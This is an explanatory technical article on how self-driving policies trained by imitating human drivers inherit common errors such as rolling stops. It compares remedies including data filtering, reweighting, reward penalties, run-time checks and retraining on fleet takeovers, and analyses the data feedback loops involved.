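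It is unclear from these accounts whether the workers were grading the driving or marking objects in the video, and the consequences would differ. If a grader ignores the sign, clips of illegal turns pass and the policy learns from them. If a worker leaves the sign unmarked, any part of the system that learns from the markings may never learn to recognise it. In the earlier example of a network that couldn't read such a sign, the sharpened policy turned right on red even though 95% of drivers there had waited. An instruction to leave the sign unmarked could therefore produce a fault that hardly any driver had committed.

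In late 2023, a Tesla owner who was still waiting for the next version of the software commented under Greenspun's post that the car sometimes tried to turn right on red where a sign forbade it. The car may just have missed the sign, so the comment is weak evidence that the instructions had any effect.

Other features of the job could also raise the false-pass rate. One batch can contain clips from several countries, and the worker has to know each country's rules. Four workers told Business Insider that software set how long they should spend on a clip, and that people who consistently took longer could expect poor performance reviews. A second measure tracked their active time, with targets of five to seven and a half hours a day. These measures discourage workers from taking a second look at a clip, which they may need to do to distinguish a full stop from a roll at 1 mph.

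Tesla's 2025 recruiting page for the Utah office asks for attention to detail but no experience in AI or data labeling, and promises training on site. What the training covers matters more than the lack of experience, because without the right training a new labeler will judge driving by how she and everyone she knows drives.

### Faults that attract attention

In 2026, Reuters interviewed former Tesla staff, including nine labelers who had marked examples of good and bad driving and passed problems on to engineers. Five of the nine described a harried workplace where priorities shifted with instructions from Musk and the engineers. They also said monotonous work and generally low pay kept turnover high. Reuters did not see the videos they described, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

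Four of the former employees said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch and blinded a camera, shutting the system down. Another followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings. According to InsideEVs, Business Insider had reported something similar in July 2024, when its sources said they had been told to prioritize problems experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their drives.

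Complaints help find faults that surprise people but are poor at finding shared habits, because an owner who rolls through a stop sign every morning is unlikely to post a video of the car doing the same. Speeding fits this pattern. The former labelers said they saw it regularly, but engineers treated it as a low priority.

The labelers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them. A labeler who sees one rolling stop from each of 50 intersections can't tell that drivers at one of them nearly always roll through. She would need to see the clips grouped by place.

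### Why drive like a person at all?

Tesla had reasons to want a car that drives like a human. Teslarati, also drawing on the biography, describes a demonstration in which Shroff showed Musk a car driving around trash bins and other debris. Because the car had learned from people, it could avoid the obstacles even where that meant breaking some rules, whereas a car that refused to cross a painted line would have been stuck.

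Lang's engineers at Li Auto often found that changing one hand-written rule fixed one case and broke another, and he concluded that such rules could never fully reproduce human driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes fleet recordings as valuable partly because they capture natural interactions and regional driving habits. A car that follows local customs is also easier for other drivers to predict.

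These are good arguments for learning from people, but they don't justify ignoring a "No Turn on Red" sign. When a driver crosses a line to get around a trash bin, anyone watching the clip can see why. A driver who turns on red despite the sign usually wants to save time, and the reason for the ban, such as a crosswalk that drivers can't see until they turn, may not appear in the video. "Drive like a human" covers both cases, so graders need a more specific instruction.

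### Written criteria, second opinions and the law

Written criteria could allow a driver to cross a line to pass an obstacle if the other lane is clear, but not to turn against a sign. They would also require the company to record any decision to ignore a rule, so an auditor could question that decision.

The way a rubric combines its criteria also affects which clips pass. Xu and colleagues describe a Waymo rubric for evaluating models in which an illegal path with no other fault still scores 8 out of 10. If a company used the same rubric to select training clips and kept everything that scored 8 or more, it would keep smooth, uneventful rolling stops. To prevent this, the company would have to reject any clip with an unjustified violation, however good the rest of the driving is.

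A second grader helps if the two make their mistakes independently, so neither should know the other's verdict. In the example with a million approaches, keeping only clips that both graders pass leaves about 4,510 full stops and 2,490 rolling ones, which raises the share of full stops from 8.7% to 64%. But if the second grader also passes half of the rolling stops that the first one passed, the share reaches only 15%. If both believe that a slow roll counts as a stop, they will agree perfectly and the second grade will add nothing. High agreement between graders therefore doesn't prove that they are right, and the company still has to test them on clips whose correct answers it has established independently.

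For a rule as simple as stopping, software can check the car's speed record before anyone watches the video. Suppose this check passes 99% of full stops and 0.1% of rolling ones. Full stops then make up 83% of what remains. One grader with the original error rates raises that share to 99%, provided her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She can spend her time on what the speed record doesn't show, such as where the car stopped and whether someone was waiting to cross. Waymo combined software and people this way to find rare scenes. Xu and colleagues report that automated rules cut about 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those.

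Some evidence suggests that rule checks can guide the choice of training data. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a dataset into groups, estimated how much more data from each group would raise a driving score, and repeatedly added data from the group with the largest estimated gain. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested while using up to 80% less data. The score came from the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark. The score's terms, as listed in *NTR* (2026), don't cover stop signs, speed limits or banned turns, so a company selecting data by this score would have no direct reason to prefer examples in which the driver stops fully at a stop sign.

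Even perfect grading can only keep good examples that were recorded. If 0.5% of drivers stop fully, there is a 90% chance that none of the 20 passes recorded at an address includes a full stop.

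## Correcting an error that most demonstrators make

When only one driver in 200 stops fully at stop signs, filtering leaves few good examples, and none in many places. An operator can give the few good examples more weight in training, or pay trained drivers to record new ones. Training can also include a penalty or reward based on a direct measure of the error. Finally, the operator can leave the policy unchanged and add a separate check that overrules it on the road.

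| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Some correct examples with reliable labels | Retraining | The policy learns the places the examples came from |
| Commissioned demonstrations | Trained drivers and a list of places | Drivers' time | The policy learns whatever else sets those clips apart |
| Penalty or reward | A formula for the error and usually a simulator | Engineering and computing | The formula misses the error or changes other driving |
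| Run-time check | Reliable detection of the sign and the line | Code to write and maintain | Missed signs and conflicting rules |

### Making rare examples count more

Suppose a share p of the recorded approaches show a full stop, and each of these counts w times as much as a rolling one. Full stops then make up wp / (wp + 1 − p) of the weighted data. They become the majority when

w > (1 − p) / p

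When p is 0.5%, w has to exceed 199. At the stop sign behind the hedge, where 30% of drivers stop legally, a weight of 2.4 is enough. These weights are for a sharpened policy. A policy that samples its actions would still roll through half of the time at a weight of 199, and would need about 19,700 to stop on 99% of its approaches.

Reweighting clips can't make up for bad labels. If the company gives more weight to every clip that the grader in the earlier example approved, the share of full stops can't rise above 8.7%, which is their share among those clips. If the labels come from the car's speed record instead, the limit is 83%.

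The correct examples may also come from a few unusual places, such as an intersection where a police car often waits. A large network can learn to recognise those places, stop there and roll everywhere else. It then fits nearly every clip in the pool, so giving the correct clips more weight changes little. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found this kind of failure in image recognition in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). Giving more weight to a small group of atypical images didn't help very large networks, which tended to memorise them. Discarding part of the majority worked better. For the stop signs, that would mean throwing away about 990,000 of a million approaches, along with everything else the network could learn from them. The company could instead keep those clips and train on their steering but not their speeds.

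Choosing examples by how the car moves is easier than labeling full stops, but it may not separate correct driving from incorrect driving. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar et al., 2026) gave up to 15 times the usual weight to clips in which the driver braked or pulled away, and also trained the network to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. Together, the two changes reduced the share of red-light cases in which the planned path crossed the line from 7.3% to 6.8%, but needless stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The second change alone also achieved 6.8%, so the weighting did not clearly contribute to the reduction.

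This method would also raise the weight of rolling stops, because a driver who slows from 30 mph to 2 mph and rolls through still brakes. The red-light measure counts an error only when the recorded driver stayed behind the line, so it misses any error the driver also made. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce behaviour missing from the recordings.

### Sending drivers out to stop

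A company can have trained drivers record the missing examples at locations it chooses. Tesla's special training for full stops may have included such recordings. In *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Major (2025), the chief executive of the robotaxi developer Motional, says the company trains its system partly by imitating expert drivers. She warns that the share of difficult situations in the data needs careful control, because too many can make the policy overcautious.

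Suppose each approach takes three minutes, including the drive to the next sign. Five passes at each of 1,000 hidden stop signs would take 250 hours. Outnumbering 995,000 rolling stops with new recordings alone would take nearly 50,000 hours, or about 25 drivers working for a year. It would be faster to combine new recordings with extra weight on full stops. Recording 10,000 new full stops would take 500 hours and lower the weight needed from 199 to about 66. The main advantage of the new recordings is that they can come from 10,000 different signs, which makes memorising places much harder.

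Drivers also need to be told what to do after they stop. At the hedge, they have to stop behind the line, creep forward until they can see the cross street, and then go. If the new clips end at the line, the policy has few examples of how to continue from there.

The policy may also learn from other features the commissioned clips share. If the drivers record on dry weekday mornings in test cars whose cameras differ slightly from those in customers' cars, the policy may stop fully only when the images look similar. Recording in the same car models that customers drive, in mixed weather, would help. The same drivers should also pass through similar intersections without stop signs, so that their clips don't all show a stop.

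In simulation, software can serve as the trained driver. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, added hand-written rules to eight driving programs and ran them through 23,200 scenes with traffic signs. They then retrained PlanT-2, a policy originally trained by imitation, on up to two successful drives per scene. On maps held back from training, the share of runs in which it obeyed the sign and reached its destination rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. The researchers also gave the network new inputs for the type of sign, taken directly from the simulator without a camera, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole gain.

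### Penalties in ChauffeurNet

A penalty can discourage an action even if no demonstrator showed the alternative. Waymo researchers tried this early on. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving and found that pure imitation made it hit parked cars or get stuck behind them. They changed the training in three steps:

1. They shifted the car in some recordings by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route.
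2. They added penalties for overlapping another object, leaving the road or straying from the intended path. Some of the altered paths caused collisions, which gave the penalties errors to correct.
3. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation loss, leaving the penalties and some auxiliary prediction tasks.

The final network, trained with the imitation loss switched off at random, collided in 2 of 20 simulated encounters with a parked car. All the earlier versions collided in about half, including one trained with the weight of the imitation loss halved instead.

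Even the plain imitator handled simple stop-sign tests well, presumably because the expert drivers had stopped. None of the penalties concerned stop signs. If Bansal and colleagues had used recordings of customers who roll through stop signs, their method would probably have taught the car to do the same without hitting anything. Correcting that would require another penalty, for crossing the line before stopping.

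### Imitation combined with reinforcement learning

A penalty like ChauffeurNet's acts on a predicted path. Reinforcement learning lets the policy drive in a simulator and scores what happens. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined it with imitation by maximizing

expected total reward + λ · average of log π(a | s) over the recordings

where λ sets the importance of imitation. The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco.

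In the most difficult 1% of test scenes, the combined method collided or left the road 2.59% of the time, compared with 5.79% for behavioral cloning and 4.33% for reinforcement learning alone. All three had trained on the hardest tenth of the data. The combined method covered only 88% of the distance the human driver did, compared with 98% for cloning. Across all test scenes, an imitation method that also practised in the simulator failed slightly less often than the combined method (2.45% against 2.81%), so the benefit was mainly in hard scenes.

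Lu and colleagues note that their policy had no reward for following traffic rules and learned to follow them from its demonstrators. It would have learned rolling stops the same way.

### What the reward measures

A reward can correct an error that the demonstrator makes, provided that it measures that error. By 2026, training by imitation and then by reward was common enough for a survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate a program that drove in a simulator, then rewarded it for following three rules based on Britain's Highway Code. After imitation, the policy obeyed the speed rule on icy roads only 43.6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to demonstrations that broke the rule. After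 reward training, it obeyed every time. Compliance with the rule on yielding to pedestrians and cyclists rose from zero to between 86% and 100%, depending on the training method.

Part of the improvement may have come from more braking overall. The policy passed the yielding test if it started to slow down, and the best version braked more often than the other two on straight roads. When Dagda and colleagues removed the yielding rule from the reward, the policy still broke it only 6.1% of the time. Removing the speed rule or the distance rule instead raised yielding violations almost as much, to 5.4% and 4.4%. A stop-sign reward could likewise make a car drive slowly everywhere. The tests also scored predicted actions on recorded images, so the policy never had to handle situations created by its own driving.

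Dropping human demonstrations doesn't guarantee full stops either. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and then used to train a camera-based one. Its reward covers collisions, lane position, comfort and speeding, among other things, but not stop signs or traffic lights. Such a policy doesn't pick up the human habit of rolling through stops, but it isn't rewarded for stopping. In a separate experiment, adding a red-light reward cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six overall driving scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Those scores don't count red lights, so a company that used them to choose its software would have rejected the version with fewer violations.

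Other recent rewards have the same gap. *AXE* (2026) rewards progress and lane position and penalises collisions and leaving the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) penalises running red lights, speeding, reversing and driving the wrong way. It also applies a small penalty for each moment that passes, so a full stop scores slightly worse than a roll. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards staying close to the recorded driver's position and speed. This teaches the policy to recover from drift, but if the driver rolled through a stop, the policy loses points for stopping fully.

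Even a reward for stopping can produce bad behavior if it is poorly specified. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Waymo's rating-based score checks a path only at three and five seconds, so a policy trained on it could do almost anything in between. The paper adds checks at one, two and four seconds. Similarly, a stop-sign reward that checks only for zero speed near the sign could reward a stop in the crosswalk. The reward has to specify which part of the car must be behind which line, and it has to be given only once per approach.

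### How the old habit survives

Developers often add a penalty for straying from the imitated policy, so that the car doesn't forget how to drive while it learns the new rule. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best policy under such a penalty:

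π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(R(a, s) / β)

Here π₀ is the imitated policy, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a full stop gets r more reward than a roll, training multiplies the odds of a full stop by exp(r/β), just as oversampling multiplies them by w. To match a weight of 199, r has to be 5.3 times β.

| Extra reward for a full stop | Full stops, if 0.5% of drivers stopped | Full stops, if 30% of drivers stopped |
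|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 30% |
| β | 1.3% | 54% |
| 3β | 9% | 90% |
| 5.3β | 50% | 99% |
| 10β | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A reward that corrects behavior at the stop sign behind the hedge can therefore leave the more widespread habit almost unchanged. *SAGE* (2026) proves more generally that a weak reward can't change the imitated policy much when that policy rarely does what earns the reward.

Keeping the imitation loss, as Lu and colleagues did, has a similar effect. For this single choice, an extra reward of about 2λ brings full stops to 50%, but reaching 99% requires nearly 100λ because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the recorded action approaches zero.

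In the experiment by Dagda and colleagues, the two versions with a KL penalty yielded 86% to 90% of the time, and the version without the penalty always yielded. That version also left out a step that rescales the rewards, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

The policy also has to try a full stop before it can be rewarded for one. Dagda and colleagues sampled four actions per scene and compared their rewards. If the policy stops on 0.5% of its attempts, the car will roll on all four attempts in 98% of scenes. With a reward that counts only complete stops, those four attempts score the same and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. A reward based on the car's lowest speed would at least favour the slowest roll. Lu and colleagues found that graded penalties led to fewer failures than all-or-nothing ones. Starting from commissioned demonstrations would also help, since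 the policy would already have learned to stop.

### Overruling the policy on the road

A run-time check blocks the wrong action without changing what the network has learned. At a stop sign, it would examine each planned path and replace it with braking if the car was about to cross the line without having stopped. In 2018, Bansal and colleagues similarly suggested restricting a network to paths that obey the speed limit.

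Choosing among the policy's own plans isn't enough to correct a habit this common. If each plan has a 0.5% chance of including a full stop, there is a 53% chance that none of 128 independently sampled plans does. The check therefore needs its own way to brake. It must also record that the car has stopped, or the car will never leave. The policy then has to pull away from a standstill at an empty intersection, which hardly any of its demonstrators did.

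Smirnova and colleagues tested rules of this kind on PlanT-2 without retraining it. The share of runs that obeyed the sign and reached the destination rose from 5.9% to 67.3%, close to the 72.3% they achieved by retraining the model on new demonstrations. But the model with rules collided in 28.5% of runs, compared with 12.0% for the retrained model. The test also gave the rules direct access to the sign that applied, whereas a real car would have to find it with its cameras or a map. A hedge that hides the cross street may hide the sign too.

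A check that covers only a short distance ahead can act too late. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in a second, and stopping within that distance takes emergency braking. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. By the time a planner with a short horizon takes the sign into account, every available path may break a rule. The paper's planner takes the sign into account as soon as the sensors detect it, and ranks the rules in case they conflict.

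Rules also need exceptions, and someone has to foresee each one. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) encodes an exception for ambulances, which may pass red lights. A stop-sign rule needs one for when a police officer is waving traffic through. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) recommends that a car that has to break a rule do so as little as possible and, ideally, record an explanation that others can check.

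For the stop sign, the best permanent correction seems to be training on commissioned demonstrations and then rewarding full stops. The demonstrations show the whole manoeuvre, and the reward can outweigh the majority of examples that contain the error. A run-time check is quicker to introduce and can protect people in the meantime. Oversampling the existing correct examples is worth trying first if they come from many places.

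### Tests before release

The company should test the corrected context, similar contexts and general driving separately, because a single average can hide a failure in any of them.

To test the corrected context, the company needs to use stop signs at places that supplied no training clips. If the car stops properly on about 300 independent approaches without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the car rolls through signs like those less than 1% of the time. The company needs to test hidden signs separately, on another 300 or so approaches.

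Removing the sign from a simulated scene shows whether the car is responding to it. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 scenes with and without stop signs, and their network behaved correctly in all of them. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the meaning of each sign, their retrained policy's success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the policy had not just memorised the roads. The painted line must also be removed, since the car could be stopping for that instead. In Smirnova and colleagues' test, the policy still obeyed the rule at every crosswalk, where the markings and pedestrians were enough for it to do so.

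Needless stops are most likely in similar contexts, so the tests should include yield signs, green lights, intersections with no sign, and stop signs that face another road. If a fleet's 1.3 million cars each pass ten green lights a day, a rise in the rate of needless stops from 3.2% to 3.9%, as in *RedLight-VLA*, would add about 91,000 needless stops a day. Reliably detecting a rise of that size takes about 11,000 independent green-light approaches with each software version.

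General driving tests should cover collisions, hard braking, progress and poor camera images. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), standard reinforcement learning made an already robust policy slightly worse on altered images. With blurred cameras, the policy made more progress but had a smaller safety margin.

A successful correction increases prediction loss on customers' recordings. If 0.5% of customers stop fully, a policy that stops at the same rate has an average loss of 0.03 on that choice, while a corrected policy that stops 99% of the time has a loss of 4.6.

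The simulated traffic must also be able to react. If the recorded driver rolled through and the new policy stops, a following car that only replays its recorded path may hit the stopped car. In a sample of 80 difficult scenes, Lu and colleagues counted 15 collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit their policy's car after the policy had departed from the recording. Real drivers would usually brake, but some who expect the car ahead to roll through may brake late, so the company also needs tests with a car following closely behind.

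## Driver takeovers and retraining on the fleet's own driving

Tests before release can't cover every road, so some errors reach customers, and every car has the same ones. Supervising drivers then have to catch them. When a driver takes over, her car can record what the policy was doing and what she did instead. But it can also record the many hours when she lets the policy drive. If the company adds those hours to the next training set as examples to imitate, the policy learns from its own driving.

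### From DAgger to takeovers

Learning from corrections largely goes back to DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train a first policy on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
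3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

Ross's kart-racing policy learned this way, and after 15 rounds of one lap each, it never fell off the track. In another test, the expert was a program that played *Super Mario Bros.* almost perfectly. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so a policy cloned from its play often got stuck in front of one. DAgger added those positions to the training data, along with the expert's actions for getting unstuck.

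If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert over T steps, because errors compound. With DAgger, the policy makes at most about uTε extra mistakes, plus a constant. In this second bound, ε is the rate of disagreement in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from then on. If ε is 0.1% and T is 200, the first bound is 40 and the main term of the second is 0.2u.

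Both bounds compare the policy with the expert. If the expert stops in the crosswalk at the stop sign behind the hedge, he will label that as the right action in step 3, and DAgger will train the policy to do the same.

Customers can't label every moment of a drive afterwards, so a fleet needs a version of DAgger that requires less of them. *SimPT* (2026) describes two. In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over and when to hand back control, much as a supervising driver does. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky, but only a limited number of times. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends the idea to many robots that share a few remote supervisors and run the same policy, so a correction to one robot can improve all of them.

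In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) also used the timing of takeovers to weight the training data. Their operator took about two seconds to react to a mistake, so they gave zero weight to the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover. They raised the weight of the takeovers until these made up half of the training data. Treating the actions before a takeover like any others made the policy worse.

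### What corrections achieved in recent experiments

Corrections can improve a policy far more than the same number of ordinary demonstrations. *DreamVLA* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, starting with 200 recordings and adding 200 in each of three DAgger rounds. Success rates rose to 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%, compared with 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% after training on 800 ordinary expert recordings. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the six-point difference on the second task could be chance, but the differences on the first and last are too large to be.

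*Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger raised average success on real robot arms from 23.8% to 77.5%. In one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth.

The largest of these experiments, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots. Takeovers raised average success on five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, but on the three harder tasks, training with takeovers from a single robot could leave the policy worse than before. The paper suggests the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour. *BEE* (2026) reports a similar failure on a phone-charging task. After DAgger training with 20 additional episodes, the policy succeeded 63.3% of the time, less often than before.

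Researchers have begun to treat drivers' corrections with more caution too. *TakeAD* (2025) first imitates an expert's takeovers, then trains the policy to match the expert's preferences in those situations. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) assumes that real drivers' takeovers are imperfect. It uses them to train a scorer that rates possible paths, and uses the scorer to improve the driving model. This could reduce the effect of a clumsy correction, but a scorer trained on drivers who share a habit is unlikely to rate that habit badly.

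### When the driver does nothing

A driver who always stops in the crosswalk at the stop sign behind the hedge will probably not take over when her car does the same. Her not taking over may mean that she approves, didn't notice, or wasn't watching.

Some methods count the absence of a takeover as approval. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues train a policy to stay within what the supervisor considers good enough. Their method labels the car's driving well before a takeover as good enough, the last stretch before it as bad, and the person's own actions as examples to imitate. The method is efficient enough that a car learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. But if nobody takes over at the hedge, the method labels the crosswalk stop as good enough.

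Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a policy can learn little from the absence of interventions. In their example, a supervisor intervenes whenever a simulated spacecraft descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid interventions stayed in the air and never landed. Their remedy, RIFT, penalises interventions while keeping the new policy close to the old one. That helps when the old policy had roughly learned how to land. At the hedge, neither kind of stop prompts a takeover, so nothing in RIFT would push the new policy away from the old one's habit.

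Takeovers can bring back an error that the company has corrected. Suppose the updated car stops legally at the hedge, but on 5% of passes an impatient driver presses the accelerator and rolls into the crosswalk. Suppose also that takeovers supply 2% of all samples and the car's own driving supplies the rest. If takeovers are given half of the total weight, each takeover sample counts 49 times as much as a sample of the car's driving. Takeovers then make up 72% of the weight at the hedge, and a sharpened policy goes back to stopping in the crosswalk.

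Takeovers work much better when the car does something that bothers its driver. *How Tesla Used a San Francisco Neighborhood to Improve Its Driverless Technology*, an article in The Information, describes a case in San Francisco's Sunset District. According to a former employee, Tesla's team noticed that drivers there frequently took over from Full Self-Driving. The cars often hesitated when turning left on two-way streets, some of which have public-transport lanes down the middle. Tesla sent dozens of test drivers to the neighbourhood, and its engineers worked on quick software updates for the test cars.

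The account comes from one person, but the mechanism is plausible. A car that hesitates in the middle of a turn annoys and may frighten drivers, so those who would have completed the turn take over, and the takeovers cluster in one place. A smooth roll through an empty intersection, by contrast, saves the driver a few seconds.

A company that judges its software by takeovers will therefore tend to underestimate the errors that the software shares with drivers. Reuters reported that two screens in Tesla's Utah office showed the miles driven between interventions. That figure might well improve after an update that taught the cars to roll through stop signs as their owners do, because the owners would have less reason to take over.

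### How an error can outlast the habit that caused it

Suppose 55% of human drivers make an error in some context. A sharpened policy trained on their driving makes it every time. For the next dataset, the company takes half of its recordings of that context from people driving by hand and half from the fleet. Meanwhile the drivers have improved, and only 40% of them still err. The error's share of the new data is

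0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70%

The retrained policy still errs every time, although most people no longer do. Now suppose that supervising drivers take over in half of the cases where the policy is about to err, and that correct driving replaces the error in the recordings. The share becomes

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%

and the error disappears. In general, if the fleet supplies a share f of the data, a fraction h of human drivers err, and supervisors correct a fraction q of the policy's errors, then

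error's share = (1 − f)h + f(1 − q)

This assumes that the network recognises the context, that every recording counts equally, that the company treats the fleet's driving as examples to imitate, and that the new recordings replace the old ones. If the company instead keeps as many of the original human recordings as new ones, the two shares become 62.5% and exactly 50%, so even with the takeovers the policy is only on the verge of changing.

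The takeover rate also probably depends on the drivers' own habits. If the people who take over are exactly those who would have driven correctly, q equals 1 − h, and the formula reduces to h whatever the fleet's share. In that case takeovers keep the loop from making matters worse, but they can't remove an error that most drivers make. With h at 55%, drivers would correct 45% of the policy's errors, but they would need to correct more than 55% to remove the error.

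A policy that samples its actions would not get stuck in this way. It would start with an error rate of 55%, so the error rate in the new data would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 55%, or 47.5%. If human drivers stayed at 40%, the rate would fall to about 44% in the next dataset and approach 40% in later ones.

### When the bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2023) analysed such loops in *Data Feedback Loops*, using image labels and text instead of driving. In their opening example, two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always picks the more likely label labels every new photograph "nurse". If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%.

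In their general model, people add m new examples in each round and the model adds k. The quantity δ is the largest gap that training creates between the bias of a model's output and the bias of its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then however many rounds follow,

total increase in bias ≤ δ(m + k)/m

A gap of one percentage point can therefore grow to at most two when people supply half of the new data, and to at most ten when they supply a tenth. A policy that samples accurately has a small δ. The sharpened policy in the driving example turned 55% into 100%, a gap of 45 points, which is too large for the bound to keep the error below 100%.

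Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. One classifier was trained on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In a harder task, 70% of the people in certain kinds of photograph were female, but the first model already labeled 90% as female. After 16 rounds this rose to 97%, or to 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. With text, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 under a method that searches for highly probable sentences, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 under a sampling method.

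The dog classifier also always chose its most probable label, yet it hardly amplified the bias. Most of those pictures are easy to tell apart, and Taori and Hashimoto note that classifiers that fit their training data very closely can reproduce its mixture of labels. A driving network that memorised individual stop signs might likewise roll through about 55% of them and stop at the others. The driving example jumps to 100% because its network sees only one context and always picks the majority action.

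Later work supports the view that amplification is avoidable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on their own output and found that their traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Where a trait did grow, changing the random seed generally stopped it, and the growth tended to come with a collapse into repetitive text. According to the paper, this collapse makes the threat self-defeating. That is less reassuring for cars, because a policy can roll through every stop sign and otherwise drive well. The language models also learned from sampled output, which should be more stable under Taori and Hashimoto's theory.

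Human selection adds a further risk. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reviews work showing that choosing which outputs to keep acts like training on people's preferences, which can improve a model or amplify a bias. The first paper recommends watching for undesirable traits that human graders are likely to reward, and in driving, a smooth rolling stop would be an obvious example.

A bounded bias also means only that the policy stays close to what people do, errors included.

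### Keeping the error out of the next dataset

Operators can keep some of the fleet's driving for retraining. In the second stage of the 96-robot experiment, operators labeled each run a success or a failure, and the policy imitated only the successful ones. The method gave extra weight to parts of those runs that resembled the moments before failures. Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% without any new demonstrations or takeovers. The labels were the outside standard, so in the hedge example they would have to record where the car stopped. Even then, a policy that always makes the error there would produce no successful runs to imitate.

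The most useful precaution is to record whether the human or the system was driving at every moment. Liu and colleagues label each sample as a demonstration, a takeover, the robot's own action or an action shortly before a takeover. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) stores a similar marker with every time step, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* also records which version of the policy chose each action. A carmaker could do this without identifying the driver. It should also record when a lane-keeping assistant was on, and whether the driver took over with the brake, the steering wheel or the accelerator.

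In the example with takeovers, these labels would let the company keep only the driving by people. Out of every 100 recordings, it would keep 50 of manual driving, including 20 with the error, and 25 of correct takeovers. The error's share would fall from 45% to 27%.

If the company does want to imitate the fleet's driving, it can cap the fleet's share. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends such a cap for models trained on their own output, and says that the safe level depends on the task. For a sharpened policy that always errs in one context, the formula above gives these limits:

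| Human drivers who err | Largest safe fleet share without takeovers | Errors that supervisors must correct if the fleet supplies half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | More than 10% |
| 30% | 29% | More than 30% |
| 40% | 17% | More than 40% |
| 55% | None | More than 55% |

The cap has to apply within each context. The fleet's own driving might make up only 20% of the pool but 80% of the recordings at an intersection where nearly everyone leaves the system on. As more owners use the system for most of their trips, recordings of manual driving will become scarce in the places where people trust the system.

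The same review advises keeping a permanent core of human data and mixing it into every round. A fleet operator could start this set with recordings from before the first release and add recordings of people driving with the system off. Comparing the policy with this set would show whether the policy is drifting away from human driving. The set needs regular additions because roads and habits change, whereas Taori and Hashimoto assume in their analysis that human behaviour stays fixed. The recordings also need checking against traffic law, because the original drivers stopped in the crosswalk too.

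The company should keep a list of every context it has corrected and retest each one in every release. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each update improved some behaviours and made others worse, so one successful test at Joppa would not show that the red-light fault was permanently fixed. After release, the cars can count errors whether or not a driver takes over. If the fleet passes hidden stop signs 2,000 times a day and the rate of crosswalk stops rises from 1% to 2%, the daily count rises from about 20 to about 40. Random variation is typically only four or five a day, so the company could notice the change within a day, before those recordings enter the next dataset.
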